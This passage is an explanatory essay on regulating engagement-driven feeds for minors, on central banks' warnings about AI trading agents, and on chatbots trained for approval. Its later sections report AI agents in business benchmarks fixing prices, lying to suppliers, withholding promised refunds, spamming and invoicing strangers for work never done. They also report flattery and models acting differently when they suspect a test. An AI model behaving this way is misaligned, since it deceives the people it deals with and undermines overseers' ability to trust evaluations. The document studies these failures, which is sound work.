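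The Commission has since added preliminary findings to the case, on TikTok's protection of minors in July and on its recommender system on November 6. The November finding concerns feeds that repeatedly show someone similar videos about sadness, isolation or body image because of what that person watched before (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). In July, the Commission also reached a preliminary finding against Facebook and Instagram over the same kinds of addictive features. The companies can contest all of these findings before the Commission decides on any fine.

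### California's law on feeds for minors

A 2024 California law directly restricts how platforms rank posts for minors. Without a parent's consent, a platform may not give a minor a feed that selects posts using information about that user, such as what the user watched before. Minors may still search for posts or follow particular accounts. The law also limits notifications at night and during school hours. If a parent allows a personalized feed, the default limit is one hour a day.

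Technology companies argue that choosing what to show people is a form of speech. The US Supreme Court partly agreed in 2024, when it said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects posts according to its own standards. The Court left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behavior. In 2025, a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked its rule on hiding like counts.

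On August 5, 2026, a federal judge in California ruled against Meta and TikTok, finding that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech, PPC Land reported. The next day, Biedscheid declined to order changes to Meta's algorithms, partly because he thought the First Amendment probably protected them. Higher courts will have to resolve the disagreement.

The distinction the Supreme Court left open could lead the law to give more protection to feeds that depart from pure engagement. A company whose feed only maximizes predicted watch time isn't expressing a view about what is worth watching, so it has a weak claim that the feed is its speech. The claim is stronger if the company adds its own judgments of quality, as YouTube did when it demoted conspiracy theories.

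### Speech and privacy objections

Free-speech advocates object to time limits and feature rules as well as orders on ranking. Kosseff (2026) argues in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal* that the settlement includes restrictions on speech that states could not impose directly. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Jackson that users may have no way to challenge the settlement because Meta agreed to its terms. Ruane considers some changes reasonable, such as quieter notifications, but fears that a duty to keep sexual content from minors could lead to censorship of material on LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

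Any rule for minors also requires a platform to know which users are minors. Reason's *A Jury Hit Meta With a $375 Million Verdict* (2026) warns that age checks would link accounts to people's real identities, making it easier for governments to monitor them and for criminals to steal their data. This is the most practical of the objections, since it affects adults too and does not depend on how courts classify a feed. Biedscheid ruled that a federal law on children's privacy prevented him from ordering Meta to collect children's personal data to check their ages, and settled for measures he called "far from ideal or sufficient".

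### Limiting use, removing features or changing the goal

| Action | Time | Features | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico judgment | 90 hours a month | Fewer notifications; like counts hidden by default | No change to the formula; minors' accounts not recommended to unconnected adults |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Two hours a day; overnight lockout | Like counts hidden and autoplay off by default | Optional chronological home feed |
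| Commission's suggestions for TikTok | Effective breaks, including at night | Infinite scroll disabled over time | Recommender adapted |
| California's law | One hour a day of personalized feed by default | Fewer notifications | No personalized feed without a parent's consent |

A time limit is the easiest remedy to check and doesn't require anyone to judge what teenagers watch. It is also crude, because an hour of piano lessons counts the same as an hour of videos about extreme dieting. It works best against harms that grow with time spent on the feed, such as sleep loss, though an overnight lockout targets sleep loss more precisely than a monthly total does.

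Removing a feature can be more selective than limiting time. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, turning off autoplay should mostly cut the unwanted part of a session, whereas a time limit also cuts the part the user wants. In a small experiment by Schaffner and colleagues, Netflix users who turned autoplay off watched less. But a company still maximizing engagement can design another feature with the same effect, so a list of banned features needs regular updating.

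Changing the goal would remove the reason to design such features, but it is the hardest remedy to write into an order, because a company can call its goal "satisfaction" and still measure it mostly by time spent. California avoids this problem by taking away the personal data, as recent pricing laws do, but this also removes the benefits of personalization, such as finding a good mathematics channel.

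Regulators could instead set a measurable outcome and leave the formula to the company. They could base the outcome on one of the Commission's warning signs, for example by capping the average time that minors spend on TikTok after midnight. Goodhart's law would apply to that number too, because TikTok could meet the target by making the app harder to stop using at 11 p.m. A regulator would therefore also need to watch total sleep or evening use.

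## AI trading agents and the warnings of central banks, 2024 to 2026

Central banks are trying to act on AI trading agents before firms depend on them, whereas the courts and regulators in the social media cases were judging products that teenagers had used for years. Since 2024, Bank of England officials have warned that programs trained to maximize profit might all trade the same way, restrain competition without any agreement to do so, or learn to profit by making markets unstable. The officials describe these as future risks, and the best evidence for them comes from simulations.

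### Two imagined traders

Jonathan Hall, a former trader who sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), set out the argument in May 2024. The committee's job is to find and reduce threats to the UK financial system. Hall called his argument an extended thought experiment and said he was not describing anything he saw in the market, but several of its steps rest on experiments or past events.

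Hall's first imagined trader is a neural network that estimates what each asset is worth, then buys the underpriced ones and sells the overpriced ones. He sees no reason why such a network could not one day match a brilliant human analyst, though this is an assumption. If it did, investors would move their money from human traders to the network, as they already have in the fastest kinds of trading. Early in his career, Hall raced rivals to trade on newly published US employment figures, but he says no sensible person now expects to make money that way.

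Prices would become more accurate in quiet times, but Hall worries about what the network would do in a shock. In 2014, researchers showed that an imperceptible change to a picture of a panda could make an image classifier label it a gibbon with extremely high confidence. A tiny price movement might similarly switch a trading network from buying to heavy selling. The image result is solid, but its extension to trading is a guess. Hall's next point, that funds need more leverage to keep up their returns as more money pursues the same strategy, has better support, because funds increased their leverage for this reason before August 2007.

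Hall's intuition is also that firms will settle on similar networks, because once they agree which design earns the most, none has a financial reason to pay for a different one. Human traders differ partly because each can absorb only a little of the available information. Networks that process all of it might reach the same conclusion and sell at the same moment.

The second imagined trader is a program that predicts other traders' orders. If a bond is underpriced but a large fund has more to sell, the program sells too, which pushes the price further below the bond's real worth. High-frequency programs already do something similar over very short periods. Some send small orders and observe the response, while others detect a large institution's order and trade in the same direction. Hall imagines a network that learns to do this on a larger scale, in a market where its actions change how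 other programs behave.

The last step has the least support. A program that profits from sudden imbalances would gain by making them bigger or more frequent. It might trade normally for years and then amplify a shock when one arrived. Hall cites no experiment in which this happened. The program would have to be able to discover the strategy, have enough money to move prices, and gain more than it lost in the turmoil. Human traders have the same incentive, and laws against market abuse are meant to restrain them.

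### Simulated traders that hold back

Hall based the claim that trading programs can learn to collude on an early version of *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). The researchers replaced the well-informed traders in an economic model of a market with Q-learning programs, the type used in the pricing simulations. Each program maximized its profit on the current trade plus its discounted future profits. Hao Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the market as a repeated version of the model economist Albert Kyle proposed in 1985. In Kyle's market, some traders know what an asset is worth, others trade for unrelated reasons, and the price responds to the total of all their orders.

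A simplified example shows why informed traders might hold back. Suppose a share trades at $100, two traders know it is worth $112, and every share they buy raises the price by one cent. Both pay the final price.

| Shares bought | Final price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 each | $108 | $1,600 each |
| 300 each | $106 | $1,800 each |
| 450 and 300 | $107.50 | $2,025 and $1,350 |

The first row is the competitive result, since neither trader can do better than buying 400 shares when the other buys 400. If both buy only 300, they pay less and earn more. But the price then moves only halfway to the share's real value instead of two-thirds of the way, so everyone else learns less from it about what the share is worth. Either trader could earn $225 more by buying 450 while the other still bought 300.

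Dou and colleagues found two ways in which the programs came to hold back anyway. One is the threat of punishment, which works when there is little noise, meaning that unrelated orders do not move the price much. If those orders typically move the price by 20 cents, a final price of $107.50 instead of $106 shows that somebody bought more than 300 shares. The programs learned to trade cautiously while the price stayed within the expected range and aggressively after it left that range. In the example, a trader that stopped holding back would gain $225 once and then lose $200 every time the two competed afterwards. This behavior also required many investors who trade without regard to information about the asset's value.

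If unrelated orders typically move the price by $5, an extra $1.50 goes unnoticed and the threat fails. The programs still made more than the competitive profit because of an error in how they learned, which Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. A large order loses more than a small one when the price moves the wrong way. After a few unlucky results, a program's estimate of what large orders earn falls so low that it stops placing them and never gets the results that would correct the estimate. Overestimates don't last in the same way, because the program keeps acting on them and the results correct them.

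This excessive caution is profitable only if the programs share it. In the example, a trader that buys 300 shares while its rival buys 450 earns $1,350, less than it would earn by competing. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues attribute the combined results to "both artificial intelligence and stupidity". Prices can become less accurate, and liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, can fall. According to Hall, the programs' profits in some settings were almost as high as a full cartel's.

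The columnist Aaron Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the Wharton paper says the trading programs had no agreement, communication or intent. But the word fits the programs that learned to punish each other, by the same test economists applied to the pricing programs. Brown's objection is stronger for the programs that were merely too cautious. Their high profits are also less likely to last, because firms have a reason to fix the mistake.

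New traders could also break up either arrangement. If a third informed trader entered the market in the example while the first two were buying 300 shares each, it would do best to buy 300 as well. That would raise the price to $109 and cut the first two traders' profits from $1,800 to $900 each. A simulation with a fixed number of informed traders is therefore a better guide to small, specialized markets than to large ones that any fund can enter.

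### Exploiting investors who follow trends

In October 2026, Goldstein and Dou, two of the same researchers, published work closer to the last step of Hall's argument. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports that they showed how informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate "positive-feedback investors", who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall.

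A hypothetical example shows how such a scheme could make money. A share trades at its true value of $100, and each share bought or sold moves the price by one cent. Trend followers buy 150 shares for every dollar the price rises and sell 150 for every dollar it falls.

| Step | Price before | Price after | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program buys 200 shares | $100 | $102 | $101 |
| Trend followers buy 300 | $102 | $105 | $103.50 |
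| Program sells 200 | $105 | $103 | $104 |
| Trend followers sell 300 | $103 | $100 | $101.50 |

The program makes $600 and the trend followers lose $600. The price has risen 5% and fallen back without any news about the company. A program that looked only one step ahead would not pay $101 for a share worth $100, so the scheme depends on planning. If several programs try it at once, each has a reason to sell before the others do, so they would need to coordinate.

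Investors can behave this way without believing in trends. Stop-losses and leverage limits, precautions that made the losses of 2007 worse, would also make a fall in prices more profitable for a program that could start one.

The Wharton research makes Hall's fear more specific by identifying who would lose money and how. It is evidence that the strategy could work, but not that any trading firm's program has found it. Trading costs would reduce the profit in a real market, and the strategy would fail if there were few trend followers or if other traders recognized that the price was too high and sold.

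### What officials saw and what they feared

The FPC adopted much of Hall's argument in an April 2025 report. The Guardian's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* (2025) quotes the committee's warning that models "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. The committee also feared that programs could collude or manipulate markets without their managers' knowledge, and that an error in one widely used model could lead many firms to take too much risk at once. The Guardian cites an International Monetary Fund finding that more than half of the patents of high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now relate to AI, though patents are much better evidence of what interests firms than of what they use.

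That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding, in which many programs buy or sell together, as a potential risk.

The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the charge on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She wrote that firms did not yet appear to be using generative or agentic AI in a way that threatened the whole system. But she said more of them intended to use it, so the risk was likely to grow, possibly quickly.

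At a European Central Bank conference in June, Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. She feared that agents reacting the same way to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones.

In November, Hall again warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents are to control, individually and in groups. It linked them to a greater threat from cyberattacks and operational failures. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the FPC also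 examined what could happen if agents at different institutions reacted to similar information or to one another.

The same Bank report does describe an amplified market move, but it came from a familiar source, hedge funds that had borrowed heavily to make similar trades in government bonds. When the funds cut their borrowing, they helped push up French bond yields. The Bank's warnings about trading agents grew more urgent between April 2025 and November 2026 mainly because AI agents became more capable and firms planned to use more of them.

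### How much trading do learning agents do?

The most detailed evidence, a survey by the Dutch financial regulator, predates Hall's 2024 speech. It found that firms trading with their own money used machine learning widely, but mostly simple statistical methods instead of neural networks. Their models used recent prices, volatility and the orders waiting on the exchange, not estimates of what a company or bond was worth. Most of the firms thought reinforcement learning might be promising in the future. Hall also understood that firms used neural networks to discover trading signals, which they then built into simpler and more predictable programs.

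Breeden's account suggests that caution persisted into 2026, at least for AI that acts by itself. Her source was a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, so it reflects what practitioners were willing to describe. The Bank does not regulate some important trading firms and learns about them through meetings. It could therefore be slow to notice if a few large funds gave learning agents control of their trades.

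### The case for more AI trading

If AI agents take over more trading, they could improve markets by absorbing more information than people can and correcting wrong prices sooner. That would help anyone who relies on those prices to invest or borrow. Hall accepts this benefit, and also thinks it quite possible that new AI models will at first make markets more diverse and resilient. Networks trained on different data, with different settings and over different time horizons, would not all react to a shock in the same way.

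He expects the diversity to decline later, as firms copy whatever works best. This is uncertain, because copying a strategy also makes it less profitable, which gives some firms a reason to try others. But the quantitative funds of 2007 had the same reason to differ, and many still held the same stocks.

*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) argues that AI is dangerous to the financial system because it is so good at finding the best strategy. In its account, large financial firms maximize profit in normal times and their chance of survival in a crisis. The best strategy then may be to sell before everyone else, and firms using AI would start selling sooner.

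Limiting how much profit a program seeks would not prevent a rush to sell, because a program that sells to survive already has a bounded goal. But Hall's second trader would cause instability in order to earn more. It would have little reason to take that risk if its objective stopped rising at a profit it could make in calm markets.

### Stop limits, rule books and hidden incentives

Hall wants firms to give each trading network strict limits on risk and losses, with human oversight and a kill switch. He does not propose a limit on the profit goal. The controls would protect a firm from its own program, but he acknowledges that similar stop-loss rules at many firms can cause them to sell at the same time.

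He also suggests training networks on the regulators' rule book, based on a 2022 method in which the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to follow written principles. Each firm would have to adapt the rules to its own network and repeat the training, since networks can lose what they learned earlier when they learn something new.

Firms would then test the network in a simulated market with other agents, looking for conditions that make it behave badly. Hall wants these tests to search for any hidden incentive to amplify shocks, and to check that the network doesn't obey the rules only to avoid getting caught. This remedy addresses his second trader most directly, but it is also the hardest to trust. Breeden noted evidence that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use, and a simulated crisis may not resemble the real one that makes instability profitable.

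The Bank is working on such simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding. The work may also explore whether agents' objectives could include public goals such as stability. Stability would be a secondary objective, and a firm that gave it much weight would probably earn less than its competitors, so regulators might have to make it compulsory.

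### Stopping every agent at once

Breeden raised the possibility of a safeguard, similar to a circuit breaker or kill switch, that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She presented it as a question for research and did not say what would trigger it or who would control it.

A stop that applied only to AI agents could make a fall worse. Suppose a market has 100 orders to buy and 100 to sell, and agents have placed 80 of the buy orders and 60 of the sell orders. Switching off the agents leaves 20 buy orders and 40 sell orders. Exchanges would also need a reliable way to tell which orders came from agents. Halting all trading avoids both problems, but it is close to an ordinary circuit breaker and carries the same risk that traders will rush to sell before it takes effect. Learning agents might discover that tactic from experience.

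Breeden thinks that relying on a human for every action an agent takes, such as approving each trade, is unlikely to be realistic. At ten seconds per decision, a person would need almost 28 hours to approve 10,000 trades, and most of the prices would have changed by then. The reviewer may also be unable to judge the trade. Hall says that if a network suddenly switched from buying to selling, it would be extremely difficult for a person to know whether it had made an error or found something important in the pattern of prices.

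Hall would instead hold managers responsible for whatever their programs do. A manager who chose a complex network over a simpler program could not excuse a failure by saying the network had behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it. This gives managers a good reason to test their programs and limit their positions. It works less well against herding, because each manager may be able to show that their program sold for a sensible reason.

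## Chatbots rewarded for approval and AI agents told to maximize profit, 2025 and 2026

The trading agents that worry central banks are still mostly hypothetical, but companies have already trained chatbots partly on users' approval and told AI agents to earn as much money as they can. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people and withdrew it days later. In 2026, agents running simulated vending machines fixed prices, lied to suppliers and refused refunds, and several agents running real businesses lost money.

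### How approval became a reward

A chatbot's model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a further stage, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the responses are scored using reward signals, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior, much as the points given to likes and comments shaped Facebook's feed.

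Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people also approve of answers that merely please them. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. The main reward signal gives an honest criticism 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.5, while 30% of users would approve of the criticism and 70% of the flattery. If approval has a weight of w, the two replies score

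0.8 + 0.3w and 0.5 + 0.7w

The flattery scores higher than the criticism only when the weight w is above 0.75, so a small change in w around that value can reverse what the model learns.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday, April 27, by changing the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

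The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI knew what it had changed, so its diagnosis deserves weight, but it did not publish a test that removed only the new signal.

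Some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so the company released it. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured approval and usage, and a model trained to win approval should do well on those measures whether or not its answers are better.

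OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behavior problems even when user trials look good. It also said it would give testers' impressions more influence and weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, the company said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, and it began suggesting breaks during long sessions. It still counted return visits as a sign of usefulness. YouTube had similarly shifted its focus from minutes watched to satisfaction, and the same doubt applies to OpenAI's change, since someone may enjoy being flattered for months.

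Users' attachment can also make a model hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many people objected that the company brought the older model back for paying customers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Training models to win an audience

OpenAI never published figures comparing the gain in approval with the increase in flattery. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured a similar trade-off in simulations. They trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts about the news. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o-mini chose between them as 20 simulated people, each with a different biography. One training method rewarded the version that most of them preferred. A second, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict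 their comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior. The gains are percentage points above an even split in head-to-head comparisons with the untrained model, so "6.3%" means the trained model won 56.3% of the choices. The sales and election pairs combine results from different models or training methods. Each row of the table covers a single model, and all rows use text feedback.

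| Task and model | Choices won | Problem | Share of messages, before and after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

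Most of the problems remained uncommon. In sales, the increase was about three misleading pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o, which checked the messages, flagged 18 of the untrained model's pitches in one pass and 26 in each of two others, so an increase of three could easily be noise. The increase in Qwen's false posts, from 17 to 49, is much more convincing because it barely varied between passes. Across both models and both training methods, the problem measured increased in 18 of 20 comparisons.

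El and Zou also tested product descriptions on real people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost the same share as among the simulated customers. The model had therefore learned something that persuades people, but the test does not show that the false claims persuaded them.

The results also depended on the type of audience. When the simulated people had only an age, income and similar details instead of a biography, training still increased populism and misrepresentation, but on average political disinformation did not rise and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly. Real customers can look up a claim or return a product, which El and Zou acknowledge might discourage fabrication. Their results show that training for approval can make a model less truthful, but they don't show how often this would happen in a real market.

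### A year with a vending machine

The models in those experiments only wrote messages. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has AI models run a simulated business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each model starts with $500 and has a year to run a vending machine in San Francisco. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Andon Labs instructs it to "maximize profits and your bank account balance over the course of one year" and says that only the final balance will count.

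The Decoder reported that in the first version of the test in 2025, some models outperformed people while others spiraled into conspiracy theories. The 2026 models were much better at business. The balances below are averages from runs without competitors. The last column also draws on the Arena, a version in which several models run machines at the same location.

| Model | Final balance | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
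|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it had not been charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels; lied to suppliers; refused refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices; lied to customers about refunds |

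The price agreements did not always last. In one Arena game in July, every model was paying $1.50 for a bottle of water. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 and then charged $2.14, according to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. If three machines shared 90 sales at $2.15, each would make $19.50, but one that took all 90 at $2.14 would make $57.60. Opus 5 learned to do the same and broke 11 such truces over the series, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol. At one point it noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but it later moved toward similar agreements anyway, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. (In controlled pricing experiments, language models have also kept prices high without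 communicating.)

Opus 5 paid only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena games. Opus 4.6 had gone further in February, when it offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it, Inc. reported. Radio Royal quotes the model praising its own "refund avoidance".

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times and rejected it every time, but still lied to suppliers. In one run, it cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched that price. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true one was in the text the model was working from, or if the model's reasoning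 shows that it made the number up.

Newer Claude models have not consistently behaved better than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors, but had stopped the other kinds of misconduct. Several of these returned with Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes the model's plan to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could control the competitor's prices.

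GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, which is the best evidence that an agent can pursue maximum profit honestly. Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. The balances in the table come from runs with no rivals to collude with, so giving up cartels can't explain the difference.

### Project Vend and other real businesses

When an AI model ran a real shop, the first problem was that it was too generous. In 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small automated store in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes the instructions, which told the model, nicknamed Claudius, to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also told it not to order much more than would fit, which was about ten of each product in the machine and 30 in storage.

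Customers talked Claudius into discounts and free tungsten cubes, and it made large losses, according to IntuitionLabs. Staff at The Wall Street Journal later manipulated the software running a machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A profit goal gave little protection because the underlying model had been trained to be helpful, and it was talking to the people who wanted discounts.

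For the second phase, Anthropic used newer Claude models and gave them better tools, including a customer database and a better web browser. It also made Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and appointed a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Seymour turned down more than 100 requests to go easy on customers but approved about eight times as many. The weeks of losses ended. Because Anthropic made several changes together, nobody can say how much the supervisor contributed, and a supervisor built on the same kind of model is likely to share the same weakness. A required price check is less vulnerable because it applies however sympathetic the customer's story is.

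Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona received a café's lease, a budget and full authority over the business. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) describes the early trade favorably. A visitor to Andon Labs' San Francisco store in September found no customers and mounting losses.

*7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with fewer rules and worse results, in which Bottleneck Labs gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to "make as much money as possible". Over 72 hours they earned nothing, sent 2,797 spam emails and billed strangers $12,431 in invoices that Bottleneck Labs immediately voided. Most of the invoices came from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which began billing people for work it had never done after email providers blocked its messages. Grok 4.5 collected about 780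 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them unsolicited mail, and another model was idle for more than 40 hours.

### Wording, simulation or incompetence?

Refusing refunds follows most directly from the wording of the goal, because a model judged only on its bank balance loses $3.50 by paying a $3.50 refund. Andon Labs lists the day, season, weather and price among the factors that affect sales but does not mention reputation, so treating a customer well may bring nothing in return. Inventing quotes also raises the balance whenever a supplier believes them. The same goal gave every model a reason to cheat, but the models behaved very differently, and their training seems to have determined which ones cheated. Andon Labs has not reported running the same model with a softer profit instruction, which would be the obvious way to separate the effect of the wording from that of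 the training.

Misconduct could seem harmless to a model that recognizes the business as simulated, like bluffing in a card game. Andon Labs' researchers thought this was a second reason for Opus 4.6's behavior, according to Radio Royal. But Bottleneck Labs' agents billed and spammed real people, so such misconduct also happens outside simulations. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, also doubts that a model's awareness of a simulation should reassure anyone. According to TechFeed, he argues that nobody has established that models can tell a video game from real life as reliably as people can.

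In Anthropic's Fable 5.2, awareness of being tested had the opposite effect. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that the model recognized Vending-Bench and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It placed small orders, missed wholesale discounts and finished 12th. In a separate test, peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agents' behavior. The model's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed (57% to 53%). The test took only a couple of days and used a single artificial scenario. If the result holds more widely, good behavior in a recognizable test will be weaker evidence of good behavior in a real shop.

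Anthropic's own audits face this difficulty. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a closely related model, its suspicion that it was being tested shaped a real choice. Anthropic tells its models to act as though the consequences may be real, but cheema found little in the company's published results to show whether the models do.

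The giveaways at Project Vend, the 40 hours of sleep and the confusion of 2025 were failures of competence, since they made the agents poorer. Qwen's invoices are harder to classify, because billing strangers for imaginary work was both dishonest and a hopeless way to make money. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but the vending machine results suggest that more competent models are not necessarily more honest, since the 2026 models misled suppliers skillfully enough to get lower prices.

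### Limits on agents that run businesses

The simplest limit is a budget. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* had three leading models compete to make the most profit from real businesses they invented. Each of the 15 businesses had $1,000 in a bank account. A budget that the bank enforces works even if the agent misbehaves, unlike Knight Capital's position limit, which no software enforced. But a budget protects only the owner, and Qwen, which had $300 to spend, still sent strangers bills for more than $12,000.

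A minimum price, which repricing tools for Amazon sellers have long offered, would protect an owner from an agent that gives things away, provided the payment system enforces it. Requiring a person to approve large purchases would similarly limit bad orders, and it is much more practical for a shop than for a trading firm, because a shop may place only a few large orders a week. AI agents made all the business decisions for the seven vending machines that Andon Labs had installed in offices by August 2025, but they could ask the company's staff to help with ordering (Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025)). Employees who helped had a chance to notice a strange order. Neither measure would have stopped Qwen's invoices. To catch those, an operator would have to review the agent's demands for money as well as its spending.

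Rules stated alongside the profit goal can protect other people. The million-dollar benchmark described in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) banned unsolicited messages to potential customers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. These rules address the spam in the Bottleneck Labs test and the refunds refused by the agents running vending machines. All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales, and spent only $65 per business on advertising. The ban on unsolicited messages may have prevented some sales, but 77 hours is very little time to build a business, and the agents that were free to send spam earned nothing either.

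A rule also needs someone to enforce it. In the Arena, models could report misconduct to a "management" address, which always replied that it had received the report and might or might not act on it, but management never intervened. TechRepublic warns that an agent in this position may learn that complaints and ethical limits make no difference.

None of these operators told an agent how much profit was enough. A profit cap would remove an agent's reason to cheat only after the agent had reached it. Opus 5.5 lied about soda prices on the sixth day of the year, when it would still have been far below almost any worthwhile cap.
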